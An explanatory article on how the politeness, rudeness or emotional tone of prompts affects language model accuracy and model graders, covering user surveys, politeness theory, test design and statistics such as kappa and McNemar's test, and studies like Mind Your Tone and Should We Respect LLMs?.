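# How the tone and courtesy of text affect language models and the people and models that grade them

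## Where tone can enter an evaluation

Tone is the social and emotional manner of a text, which can be polite, neutral, rude, threatening or distressed. It is separate from the text's content. "What time is it?" and "Sorry to bother you, but could you tell me the time?" are the same request in different tones, and a person might well answer them differently. Researchers want to know whether language models do too. A language model is a program that has learned to predict how a piece of text continues by training on very large amounts of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on language models and answer a question by writing a continuation of it, a word or part of a word at a time. Developers rely on people and other language models to grade what a model writes, and tone could sway those graders as well.

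### How people address chatbots

Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults use AI chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily. Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI* describes a survey of 2,000 people in which nearly half were polite to chatbots and other automated services. Another 25% called themselves functional, meaning they ask and expect an answer, typically without a please or a thank you. In YouGov research reported by the broadcaster KTVZ, 49% of Americans with management duties used courteous words with AI, compared with 19% of those aged 45 to 65.

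Estimates of rudeness differ widely. In November 2026 the company Searchable estimated that 33% of US chatbot users had sworn at or insulted ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in the past year. It counted 19.1 derogatory words per 10,000 words that Americans sent, as quoted in NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* Searchable drew on millions of anonymous messages from September 2025 to September 2026, according to a Taiwanese news story by 葉 (2026), *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*. Neither writer explains how the company obtained the messages. The German industry association Bitkom asked people directly, and only 6% of its 1,005 respondents admitted to insulting a chatbot, according to heise online's *Men insult AI bots*. Yet in a survey by the company Tidio, covered in TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*, most people had sworn at a chatbot at least once, and most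 were polite even when frustrated. These numbers do not establish a single rate, because swearing is a wider category than insult and people may forget or hide what a message log would show.

According to 葉, Searchable also found that chatbots fixed the user's problem in 24% of cases with insults and 35% without. This difference does not establish that insults make chatbots worse, because 52% of the hostile messages came after the chatbot had ignored an instruction, given a wrong or invented answer, or misread the request. People swear when things are already going badly, so the cases with insults would include more stubborn problems even if the insults had no effect. Separating the two explanations requires changing the tone while keeping the problem the same.

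Google co-founder Sergey Brin said on a podcast in May 2025 that "all models tend to do better if you threaten them", as Search Engine Journal reported, and researchers have since tested the idea. Such tests on Claude are subject to Anthropic's rules, which have prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models since 12 November 2026. Ordinary frustration, criticism and adversarial testing remain acceptable, according to CubicleZombie (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude*, so a bounded experiment with rude prompts should fall within the rules.

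### From a question to a grade

A user asks a chatbot, "At what temperature does water boil at 3,000 metres?", perhaps with a greeting or an insult around the question. The answer is about 90 °C. Everything the user types is the prompt, and everything the model writes back is the response.

Graders have usually shaped a language model's responses before a user sees them. A model that has only learned to predict text may continue a question with more questions, so developers add preference training, which teaches it to produce responses that people prefer. In a common version, human raters read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a separate model that gives higher scores to the kind of response raters picked. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. If the raters were biased toward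 warm wording, the reward model could learn that bias and pass it on to the language model.

Grading happens again when someone evaluates the finished model. Anthropic's engineers call a single test with defined inputs and success criteria a task, each attempt at it a trial, and the complete record of an attempt a transcript. They run several trials per task because a model's output varies from run to run. For the boiling-point question, a few lines of code can check whether the response contains the right number. Code can't check an answer to "Explain to a child why water boils sooner on a mountain" in this way, so a human rater or a model grader has to judge it. A model grader is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes graders that give a score, often from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10, answer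 a yes-or-no question about the response, or choose the better of two responses.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) writes the grader's input as P(q, a), where P is a template with the grader's instructions, q is the question and a is the answer. All three are text and have a tone. Tone can enter an evaluation in four places: the user's prompt, the instructions to the grader, the response that the grader scores, and the user's turns in a transcript that the grader reads.

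Tone in the user's prompt can affect the model that answers. Adding "please" or "you idiot" before a question about a boiling point might change whether the model gets the number right, how much it writes, or whether it answers at all. A model's tone sensitivity is how much its output or score changes when only the tone of the input changes. Testers measure it against a neutral baseline, a version of the prompt with no courtesy, insult or emotion.

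Tone can also enter through the grader's instructions, which may say "Would you kindly score this response?" or "Score this, and don't mess it up." *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) tested instructions at five levels from rude to deferential, with model graders scoring how relevant a passage was to a search query from 0 to 3. All five levels used the same 3,498 pairs of query and passage, so any systematic difference in scores between levels has to come from the instructions.

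Tone can also enter through the response. "About 90 °C" and "Great question! Up there it's about 90 °C, and I hope you enjoy the mountains" contain the same fact. A grader that scores the friendlier one higher on a test of correctness has what *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes as tone bias, which means it mistakes polite or emotional wording for quality. *Inside the Unfair Judge* gives a general definition that covers this case. An unbiased grader gives the same average score before and after any rewriting T that keeps the facts and logic of an answer x. In symbols, E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)], where s is the grader's score and E is the average. A surface feature that breaks this equality, such as an opening apology, is an artefact.

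A grader may also read a whole conversation, including the user's turns. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026), language models scored conversations from 0 to 10 for success or picked the more successful of two. If two users receive the same correct reply about boiling water, and one thanks the chatbot while the other swears at it, a grader might score the second conversation lower. Sometimes that is fair, because an angry user is evidence that something went wrong. But it is bias if the user was angry before the reply, or if the grader was supposed to judge only the reply. A direct test would rewrite the user's turns and keep the chatbot's fixed, but no such test seems to have been published.

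The grader normally receives the user's prompt too, as the q in the template, so an insult in it can change the answer and also directly affect the grade. A tester who sees lower scores after rude prompts cannot tell from the scores alone which of these happened. Showing the grader the neutral baseline prompt instead of the rude one removes the insult's direct effect on the grade.

### Politeness and impoliteness

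Most sorting of prompts into polite and rude draws on linguistics, above all on the politeness theory that Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson published in 1978. Its central notion is face, the social self-image that people try to maintain. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish to be left free to act. A request threatens negative face because it asks somebody to do something they had not planned to do, and speakers have ways to soften it. Positive politeness builds rapport through compliments or friendliness, while negative politeness hedges, apologises and leaves the hearer a way to refuse. "I'm so sorry to trouble you" is therefore negative politeness, even though it is very courteous. A speaker can also make the request plainly (bald-on-record) or only hint at it (off-record).

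Jonathan Culpeper's account of impoliteness, from 1996, deals with speech that attacks face on purpose. Positive impoliteness attacks the wish for approval, for example by name-calling. Negative impoliteness attacks the wish for freedom or standing, by threats or condescension. Here is the boiling-point question in each manner:

| Manner | Example |
|---|---|
| Bald-on-record | Tell me at what temperature water boils at 3,000 metres. |
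| Positive politeness | You're brilliant at this, my friend! At what temperature does water boil at 3,000 metres? |
| Negative politeness | Sorry to trouble you, but could you possibly tell me at what temperature water boils at 3,000 metres? |
| Off-record | I do wonder about boiling water up here at 3,000 metres. |
| Positive impoliteness | At what temperature does water boil at 3,000 metres, you useless machine? |
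| Negative impoliteness | Tell me at what temperature water boils at 3,000 metres or I'll have you shut down. |

In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,500 prompts using all of these manners except the hint, with 100 prompts per manner in each language (English, Hindi and Spanish). A language model drafted the prompts, and fluent speakers revised them and kept the rudeness to an everyday level. Bald-on-record is closest to a neutral baseline, but some people hear a bare command as curt, which a plain question avoids. Perceptions also vary by culture. Mehta and colleagues cite earlier work in which indirect requests sometimes came across as rude.

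Hints are hard even to label. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a model sorted feedback on people's performances by politeness strategy. It matched the human labels on all 31 bald-on-record (blunt) remarks but on only 1 of 14 off-record (hinted) ones. Unlike the model, which saw only the words, the human labellers knew what each speaker privately thought. They could therefore tell that "It was interesting" was veiled criticism when the speaker's private rating was 0 out of 3.

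Neither theory clearly covers distress. Tests of tone often include prompts like "I'm panicking, at what temperature does water boil up here?", which is strongly emotional but neither flattering nor insulting.

### Tone, framing and instructions

Tone is easy to confuse with framing and instruction content. Framing is a stated purpose or stake, such as "I'm a nurse and need this to sterilise instruments". It gives the model a fact about the situation that might sensibly change the answer, perhaps by adding a warning that water at 90 °C sterilises poorly. Instruction content is a direction about what to do, such as "be brief". If a rude prompt reads "Just the number, idiot, no waffle", a short response shows only that the model followed the instruction, and the insult may have had no effect.

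Real messages mix stakes with emotion. "My son is ill and I'm terrified" contains both. *FIGS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots flatter people or fail to acknowledge their feelings, has its model grader separate stakes that the user supplies as context from disclosures of fear, hurt or self-doubt. The grader also applies a "strip test", which checks whether the chatbot's reply would still address the person who shared the feeling if the warm words were removed. Threats are also hard to classify, because "or I'll have you shut down" is hostile in manner and also states a consequence. A tester who finds that threats work would need to try a calm version of the same consequence to know whether the hostility or the consequence was responsible.

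### Accuracy, refusals, win rates and kappa

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. If it gets 80 of 100 right with neutral prompts and 84 with polite ones, accuracy has risen by 4 percentage points, the plain difference between the two percentages. (In relative terms the rise is 5%, which sounds bigger.)

The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines to answer. Whether a high rate is good depends on the prompts. Developers want a model to refuse to help with a poisoning. Failing to give a substantive answer to "How do I kill a Python process?", a harmless question about stopping a computer program, is over-refusal.

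A win rate is the share of paired comparisons in which a grader prefers one side. Some graders have to choose a side and others may declare a tie, as Gu and colleagues describe. With 55 wins, 35 losses and 10 ties, the win rate is 55% of all comparisons, 60% if each tie counts as half a win, and 61% if the tester drops the ties. Anyone publishing a win rate should therefore state how they counted ties.

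Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would give:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Suppose a human rater and a model grader each sort the same 100 responses into answers and refusals:

| | Grader: answer | Grader: refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Human: answer | 85 | 5 |
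| Human: refusal | 5 | 5 |

Suppose two people label 100 responses as answers or refusals and agree on 90 of them. If each labels 90% of the responses "answer", they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each had used the two labels equally often, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8. Chance agreement is also less likely when there are more categories. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, where the labels covered several politeness strategies, 91% agreement corresponded to a kappa of 0.88, and 70% to a kappa of 0.59.

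For scores on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large misses more than small ones. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* uses linear weights, so on its scale from 0 to 3, a miss by one point counts a third as much as a miss by three. Weighted kappa also depends on how strictly a grader scores. If people give three passages 1, 2 and 3 and the grader gives them 0, 1 and 2, the grader has ranked the passages correctly but matched none of the scores. A tone that only makes a grader harsher can therefore lower kappa without changing the ranking, or raise kappa if the grader was previously too lenient.

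## Designing a tone test and reading its result

A tone test gives a model the same tasks in different tones and compares the results. The prompts should differ only in tone, and the test should include enough questions to distinguish an effect of tone from a chance result of which questions the tester picked. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) reported that GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT, answered more questions correctly when the prompts were insulting. This is the best-known finding on the subject, but it rests on very few questions.

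### Adding a prefix or rewriting the prompt

The simplest way to change the tone is to put a sentence in front of the question. The question stays the same word for word, so the tester knows exactly what changed. Dobariya and Kumar used prefixes such as "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" for very polite prompts and "Hey gofer, figure this out" for very rude ones. But people often spread courtesy or irritation through a whole message, which a prefix can't imitate.

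A tone test can compare real prompts with versions rewritten in the opposite tone. For *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025) drew 20,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. They had GPT-4-Turbo label each prompt polite or non-polite, then rewrite it in the opposite tone while preserving the meaning and changing as little else as possible. For example, "Can you please find me a stevia-free chocolate protein powder?" became a plain "Find me" request. They kept the 15,961 pairs in which the two versions differed by at most five tokens (words or parts of words). These pairs averaged 0.932 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Any prompt without courtesy counted as non-polite, so the test mostly compares polite requests with plain ones rather than with insults.

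A model that rewrites a prompt to change its tone may also correct its errors. Alavi and colleagues checked 100 of the pairs they had excluded and found that GPT-4-Turbo had mostly corrected the user's grammar as well as changing the tone. The five-token limit removes heavy corrections, but fixing a misspelt word may not change the prompt's length. Only 20.8% of the original prompts were polite, so in about four pairs out of five a person wrote the plain version and GPT-4-Turbo wrote the polite one. If GPT-4-Turbo spells better than the users did, the polite prompts also had fewer spelling mistakes.

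A tester can check whether rewriting alone affects the result by having the same model also paraphrase each prompt without changing its tone. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* included such a paraphrase in an experiment on simple and complex wording. In the experiment, language models played Werewolf, a game in which players talk and vote to work out which of them is secretly a wolf. The neutral paraphrase changed the other players' decisions no more than rerunning the game with the original words did, which suggests that rewriting alone had little effect.

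Rewrites can also lose the meaning. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* had a model rewrite players' remarks in four manners: blunt, friendly, deferential or hinting. Two researchers then read 49 rewrites without knowing which manner the model had aimed for. Both recognised the intended manner in 84% of them, but both considered the meaning intact in only 63%. For hints, the share with meaning intact was lowest, at 8%. One hint changed the accusation that a player "looks like a wolf protecting the partner who vouched for him" to "I'll leave it to everyone else to decide what that pattern usually means." The main experiment therefore left out hints. It also left out deferential remarks, because a hedge such as "I might be wrong, but" makes a claim less certain as well as more polite.

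The two researchers agreed well about tone (kappa 0.77) but hardly at all about meaning (kappa 0.14). One flagged far more losses of meaning than the other, so the 63% figure depends a good deal on how strict that researcher was. It would help to decide beforehand what a rewrite must preserve, such as the request, the facts and the speaker's degree of certainty, and to have the researchers check each separately.

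### Matching length and varying the wording

In Dobariya and Kumar's 2025 test, the polite and rude prompts had a prefix but the neutral ones didn't, so any difference from neutral could have come from simply having an extra sentence before the question. Their later test of seven tones, reported in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), addressed this by giving every tone a prefix of 18 to 25 words.

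But matching the lengths introduced instructions that differed from tone to tone, because even a neutral sentence needs some content to reach 20 words. The neutral sentence asked for "the single letter" of the correct option and told the model to use its "parametric knowledge", meaning what it had learned in training. The polite prefix asked the model to evaluate the question "carefully".

Two baselines avoid much of this. One is the bare question, and the other puts plain filler before it, such as "The next item in this set is a question about cooking at high altitude." If a model does equally well on both, extra length is unlikely to explain a difference between the tones.

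A test with only one prefix per tone also can't show whether the tone or the particular wording caused a difference. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* used three paraphrases for each of its five levels of politeness and kept the scoring rules byte-for-byte identical. One of the three paraphrases at the most deferential level lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's agreement with human graders from a kappa of 0.45 to 0.27, but the other two did not. Someone who had tested only that paraphrase would have concluded that deference makes this grader worse.

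With several paraphrases in each tone, the tester can compare how much results vary between tones and among paraphrases in the same tone. Tone is a plausible explanation only if the variation between tones is clearly larger. Three paraphrases per tone give a rough estimate of the variation within a tone, and ten would give a much better one.

### Checking the tone

Testers often label their prompts "rude" or "very polite" on their own judgement. A program can provide a quick check. Kumar and Dobariya used VADER, which rates how positive or negative the words of a text are, from −1 to +1. Their seven prefixes scored as follows:

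| Tone | VADER score |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 0.95 |
| Very polite | 0.85 |
| Polite | 0.65 |
| Neutral | 0.00 |
| Rude | −0.09 |
| Very rude | −0.10 |
| Threatening | −0.77 |

The scores put the prefixes in the right order, but the very rude prefix, which began "Are you completely stupid?", scored almost the same as the rude one and close to neutral. Negative words and rudeness are different things. Kumar and Dobariya describe the scores as a light check, not a full validation of politeness.

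A politeness classifier, a model trained to label text by how polite it is, comes closer to measuring what the tester wants to know. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* used one from Intel, which gave the five levels average scores of 0.00, 0.68, 1.00, 2.33 and 3.00. The levels are in the right order, but the steps are uneven. The mildly rude level is only 0.32 below neutral, while the mildly polite one is 1.33 above it, so a finding that politeness matters more than rudeness could reflect the polite prompts being further from neutral. The classifier would not have caught the odd Gemini paraphrase either, since it gave all three paraphrases the same score.

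Alavi and colleagues checked GPT-4-Turbo's labels against LIWC, a program that counts words belonging to categories such as politeness. The two agreed on 81% of prompts. But GPT-4-Turbo labeled only 20.8% of the original prompts polite, so a program that labeled every prompt non-polite would have agreed with it on 79% of them.

Human labels are the most direct check of a prompt's tone, provided that the labellers do not know which tone the writer intended. Mehta and colleagues used such labels for PLUM (Politeness Levels in Utterances, Multilingual), a published set of 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish with which they compared the quality of five models' responses. Labellers agreed on the categories with an average kappa of 0.83. A model drafted the prompts, which cover 20 subjects, and fluent speakers revised them. These speakers kept the subjects varied, checked that each prompt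 sounded natural for its category, and flagged anything harmful. In Hindi and Spanish they also checked that the rudeness was plausible in that culture, because insults translated from English can sound unnatural.

A high kappa means that the labellers used the categories in the same way, but they could still share a mistaken idea of what a category is. PLUM's example of positive politeness, the friendly kind, is "Could you please help me understand how quantum entanglement works?" In Brown and Levinson's theory, "could you please" leaves the hearer room to refuse, which is closer to negative politeness. "Help me understand" also sounds like a beginner, so a model might reasonably give a simpler explanation than it would for "Explain quantum entanglement." The examples differ in length too, from three words to fourteen. These are reasons to read the prompts before using them and to check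 that the same line in each file contains the same question.

### Rude prompts that also give instructions

The most common flaw in rude prompts is that they tell the model to do something different. Kumar and Dobariya's rude prefix shows how much a short outburst can contain:

| Words in the prefix | What they add |
|---|---|
| "Do not waste my time" | Impatience |
| "or give any extra text." | An instruction to be brief |
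| "Just look at this basic multiple choice problem" | A suggestion that the question is easy |
| "and answer it immediately." | An instruction to be quick |

Only the impatience in the rude prefix is purely a matter of tone. Kumar and Dobariya also gave the models a standing instruction to show their reasoning step by step, which the rude prefix partly contradicted. GPT-4o wrote 223 tokens on average after the rude prefix and 277 after the polite one, and the instructions alone could explain the difference. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* acknowledges the same problem with its rudest instruction, which tells the grader not to waste time "with explanations".

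The 2025 test largely avoided this. Every prompt contained the same instruction to respond with only a letter and not explain. But the shared text also included "Please answer this multiple choice question", so even the very rude prompts had a "please" in them.

To separate tone from brevity, a tester can vary each on its own:

| | No instruction about length | Instruction to be brief |
|---|---|---|
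| Neutral | At what temperature does water boil at 3,000 metres? | At what temperature does water boil at 3,000 metres? Give only the number. |
| Rude | At what temperature does water boil at 3,000 metres, you useless machine? | At what temperature does water boil at 3,000 metres, you useless machine? Give only the number. |

Suppose the neutral prompts produce responses of 200 tokens without an instruction to be brief and 120 with it, and the rude prompts produce 190 and 115. Someone who compared only the neutral prompt without the instruction and the rude prompt with it would find that the response was 85 tokens shorter and attribute the difference to rudeness. Comparing all four prompts shows that rudeness shortens the response by 5 to 10 tokens and the instruction shortens it by 75 to 80.

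When Bennett (2026) separated tone from brevity in a test of six models, much of the apparent saving from rude prompts disappeared. *Does Being Rude to AI Work?* is a blog post for Arize AI, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, so it's better to treat it as a reason to run the four-way comparison than as a measurement of the effect.

### What ten runs of 50 questions can show

Dobariya and Kumar's 2025 test used 50 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as mathematics, science and history. ChatGPT's Deep Research feature wrote the questions and the answer key. The researchers put each question to GPT-4o in five tones and ran the whole test ten times. Average accuracy rose steadily from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 84.8% for very rude ones.

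The result drew wide attention. *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, an article in *Fortune* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), reported that the model did better as the prompts grew ruder. But the test had only 50 questions, and the model averaged 40.4 correct answers with very polite prompts and 42.4 with very rude ones, a difference of two questions, or four percentage points.

Dobariya and Kumar compared the tones with paired t-tests over the ten runs. Such a test takes the difference in accuracy between two tones in each run, averages it, and divides by its standard error:

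t = average difference / (s / √k)

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences across runs, and k is the number of runs. A large t gives a low p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tones had the same average. Eight of the ten pairs of tones had p-values below 0.05, and the p-value for very polite against very rude rounded to zero.

Low p-values like these only make it unlikely that the result comes from random variation between runs. GPT-4o may answer the same question differently on another run, and averaging ten runs removes much of that variation. But a different set of 50 questions might also have given a different result, and rerunning the same 50 doesn't show whether it would. Similarly, measuring two Danes and two Italians ten times each would show very precisely which pair is taller, but almost nothing about which nationality is taller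 on average.

The formula leads to the same conclusion. As k grows, the standard error shrinks, so with enough runs even a difference that comes from a single odd question will be highly significant. If the model gives identical answers every time, s is zero and the formula can't be used. This happened in a later test by Dobariya and Kumar, where Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite showed no variation between runs.

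The p-values had another, smaller weakness. Making ten comparisons gives more chances of a false alarm than making one. The Holm correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. With this correction applied to the published figures, seven of the eight significant results remain significant. But the correction can't make up for the small number of questions.

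United Nations University's *The Politeness Paradox* suggested that rude prompts may work because they are short and direct. The prefixes in this test don't fit that explanation. The rude "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" and the polite "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" both have eleven words. The neutral prompts were the shortest, but their accuracy was in the middle.

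### Counting the questions that changed

McNemar's exact test treats each question as one observation, which makes it a better guide to whether a result would hold for other questions. The tester puts the same questions in two tones and sets aside those with the same outcome in both. Among the rest, b is the number the model got right only in the new tone, and c is the number it got right only in the old one. If tone makes no difference, each of these questions is equally likely to go either way. The p-value is the probability, on that assumption, of a split between b and c at least as uneven as the one observed.

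Say a model gains four questions and loses two when the prompts turn rude. That is a net gain of two out of 50, or four points, the same as in Dobariya and Kumar's result. Six coin tosses have 64 equally likely outcomes. Fifteen of them have exactly four heads, six have five heads and one has six heads, which makes 22. Doubling this to count equally uneven splits in the other direction gives

p = 2 × 22/64 = 0.69

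So if tone had no effect, a split this uneven would occur more than two times in three.

Dobariya and Kumar published averages, not how many answers changed between right and wrong, so four gained and two lost is only an illustration. But no other split with a net gain of two would do much better, since even two gained and none lost gives a p of 0.5. Getting p below 0.05 would take at least six questions gained and none lost, a difference of 12 points on a 50-question test.

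McNemar's test needs one outcome per question. With ten runs, a tester can count a question as right if the model got it right in most of them. The tester can instead average the ten runs for each question, which uses more of the information. The next step is then to draw many new sets of 50 questions at random from the originals, with repeats allowed, and calculate the difference for each set. The spread of these differences shows how much the result depends on the choice of questions.

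Kumar and Dobariya's later test has counts large enough for a clear result. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered 503 of 570 questions correctly after the neutral prefix and 486 after the rude one. It got 25 questions right only after the neutral prefix, so it must have got 8 right only after the rude one. McNemar's test on 25 and 8 gives a p-value of about 0.005, so the change of prefix very probably mattered. But the rude prefix also asked for no extra text and an immediate answer, and the p-value doesn't show whether the insult or those instructions lowered the score.

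### The February 2026 re-run

Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, a follow-up with the same main title, ran five tones again on a 50-question set that they describe in the same terms. They again used GPT-4o and ten runs. The pattern did not return:

| Tone | Accuracy in 2025 | Accuracy in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 80.4% |
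| Rude | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 82.6% |

Very rude prompts now beat very polite ones by only 0.4 points, or a fifth of a question, down from 4 points. Neutral prompts, which had ranked in the middle, now scored lowest. OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime, or the settings may have differed. A p-value that rounded to zero in 2025 did not guarantee a similar result a few months later.

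The follow-up called GPT-4o's sensitivity to tone "weak / noisy", although very polite and very rude prompts each beat neutral ones in t-tests over runs, with p-values of 0.023 and 0.011. It called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's sensitivity "strong" because accuracy ranged from 84% for neutral prompts to 92% for very rude ones, a difference of four questions out of 50. Even if the model answered those four correctly only with the very rude prompts and did no worse on any other question, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.125, so 50 questions are too few to justify the label "strong".

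A third model, ChatGPT-5-nano, scored at least 99.2% in every tone, so no change of tone could have improved its accuracy by even one point. A tone test needs questions that the model sometimes gets wrong.

### How many questions a test needs

A tester can work out the number of questions in advance. It depends on the smallest difference worth detecting, δ, and on the share of questions whose outcome changes between the two tones, d. For the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the approximate number is

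n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

Power of 80% means that if the true difference is δ, four out of five tests of this size will give a significant result. The figure 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power.

Suppose that 10% of questions change outcome and the tester wants to detect a difference of two percentage points. Then 6% of the questions would change from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong. Putting 0.10 and 0.02 into the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0996 / 0.0004, or about 1,950 questions. About 117 of them would change to right and 78 to wrong, and the tester has to distinguish that split from an even one.

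| Difference to detect | Questions needed if 10% change | Questions needed if 20% change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 480 | 970 |
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,910 |
| 1 point | 7,830 | 15,670 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. A test of 570 questions can detect a difference of about 3.7 points if the results change on 10% of them. With 50 questions, 10% is only five, and even if all five changed in the same direction, p would be 0.06.

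The share of questions whose result changes between tones is hard to guess, so it makes sense to measure it first on a couple of hundred questions that won't be in the main test. In the Gemini comparison of neutral and rude prefixes, it was 33 out of 570, or about 6%. At that rate, detecting a two-point difference takes about 1,130 questions. More runs per question help, because fewer results then change just because the model is inconsistent, but they can't replace a wider range of questions.

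The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but ten questions about the same passage are not, since misreading the passage could affect all ten answers. The politeness experiment in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* had 2,890 replays from only 30 games. Replays of one game share its players and history, so the analysis treated each game as one independent observation.

### Large swings on single questions

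A small average difference can hide large differences on individual questions. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 198 PhD-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They asked each question 100 times with "Please answer the following question" and 100 times with "I order you to answer the following question". The second wording is more commanding than rude, so the contrast is fairly mild.

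GPT-4o answered one question correctly 61 percentage points more often after "please" than after "I order you", and another 63 points more often after "I order you" than after "please". These differences mostly cancelled out across the whole set. Meincke and colleagues counted how many questions the model got right in all 100 attempts, in at least 90, and in at least 51. GPT-4o scored the same with both prompts on the first standard, and 3.5 and 4 points higher with "I order you" on the second and third. Neither difference was statistically significant.

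One exception was GPT-4o mini, which got 6.6 percentage points more of the questions right in a majority of attempts after "please" than after the order (p = 0.006). Multiplying the p-value by six, to correct for the six comparisons between "please" and the order across two models and three standards, gives 0.036, which is still below 0.05. But the same table has 36 comparisons, including those for other changes to the prompt, and the p-value is no longer below 0.05 after correcting for all 36. Whether the result counts as significant therefore depends on which comparisons the researchers had planned to make, which is a good reason to write the plan down before the test.

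The differences on single questions need the same caution. Meincke and colleagues listed the ten largest in each direction without correcting for having looked at 198 questions. If tone had no effect, about ten of the 198 comparisons would still fall below 0.05 by chance. Seventeen of the 20 listed differences pass a strict correction, which divides 0.05 by 198 and requires a p-value below about 0.00025. The largest observed difference was 61 points, far more than the 20 or so that would be typical for the largest of 198 differences by chance alone. So some of the differences are almost certainly real, but their size is probably a little exaggerated, because picking the largest favours questions on which luck added to the effect.

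It is much less certain that courtesy caused these swings. The two prompts differ by only a few words, but a difference that small may be enough to change the model's answer to a question it answers inconsistently. One could test this by comparing two neutral wordings in the same way, such as "Answer the following question" and "Here is a question to answer". If they also produced swings of 60 points, "please" would have no special role. Someone who wants to claim that a particular question goes better with "please" should also rerun it with fresh attempts and other polite wordings, because the question was chosen for its result in the first 100 attempts.

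Other parts of the prompt mattered more than courtesy on average. When Meincke and colleagues dropped an instruction about how to format the answer, the share of questions that the model always got right fell by 8.6 points for GPT-4o and 12.1 points for GPT-4o mini. Switching between "please" and the order changed that share by 0 and 1.5 points, respectively. A tester who lets the format instruction vary along with the tone could easily mistake an effect of format for an effect of tone.

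### Measuring the noise and reading a null result

Models also change their answers when nothing in the prompt changes. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* measured this by replaying each day of its Werewolf games with the original words. In the politeness experiment, 16% of the other players' votes changed in these replays, compared with about 14.6% when one player's remarks became friendlier. Without the unchanged replays, the 14.6% could have been mistaken for an effect of friendliness.

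The politeness experiment made 12 comparisons. With 12 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 46%. One comparison had a p-value below 0.05. In that comparison, making a player blunter changed 2.3 percentage points more of the choices players make at night, such as whom to attack, but the difference was not significant after the Holm correction.

A nonsignificant result may mean that there is no effect or that the test was too small to find one. The confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, helps distinguish the two. In the Werewolf games, players rated each other's reliability from 1 to 10. Rewriting a player's remarks added no more than 0.01 points to the usual changes in these ratings, and the intervals extended about 0.01 points either side of zero, so an effect on trust large enough to matter is very unlikely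 in these games. For votes, the intervals extended about 3 points either side, so the experiment could easily have missed a two-point effect.

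## Effects of prompt tone on answer accuracy

Researchers usually use multiple-choice exams to measure whether tone changes accuracy, because each question has one right option and a program can mark the answers. Most of the larger studies draw on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of about 15,900 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law. In these studies, ordinary politeness and rudeness make little difference to accuracy, but abuse, threats and heavy flattery have lowered some models' accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

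### Eight levels of politeness in three languages

In *Should We Respect LLMs?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked language models exam questions at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese. They used 5,700 English questions from MMLU, 5,200 Chinese questions from C-Eval, and 5,591 questions from a Japanese version of MMLU that they built with translators and cram-school teachers. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in all three languages, and also tested a model specialised in each language on that language's questions.

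The politest English prompt began "Could you please answer the question below?" Level 4 was a plain order and level 2 a curt one ("You answer the question down below"). Level 1 called the model a "scum bag" and added "you know what will happen if I see any reasons". These are the scores at four of the eight levels:

| Language | Model | Politest (8) | Plain order (4) | Curt order (2) | Abusive (1) |
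|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-3.5 | 60.0 | 57.9 | 57.1 | 51.9 |
| English | GPT-4 | 75.8 | 79.1 | 76.6 | 76.5 |
| English | Llama 2 70B | 55.1 | 51.7 | 51.3 | 28.4 |
| Chinese | GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 23.3 | 22.5 | 19.6 |
| Chinese | GPT-4 | 29.7 | 30.6 | 30.3 | 29.9 |
| Chinese | ChatGLM3 | 20.6 | 20.3 | 19.4 | 20.7 |
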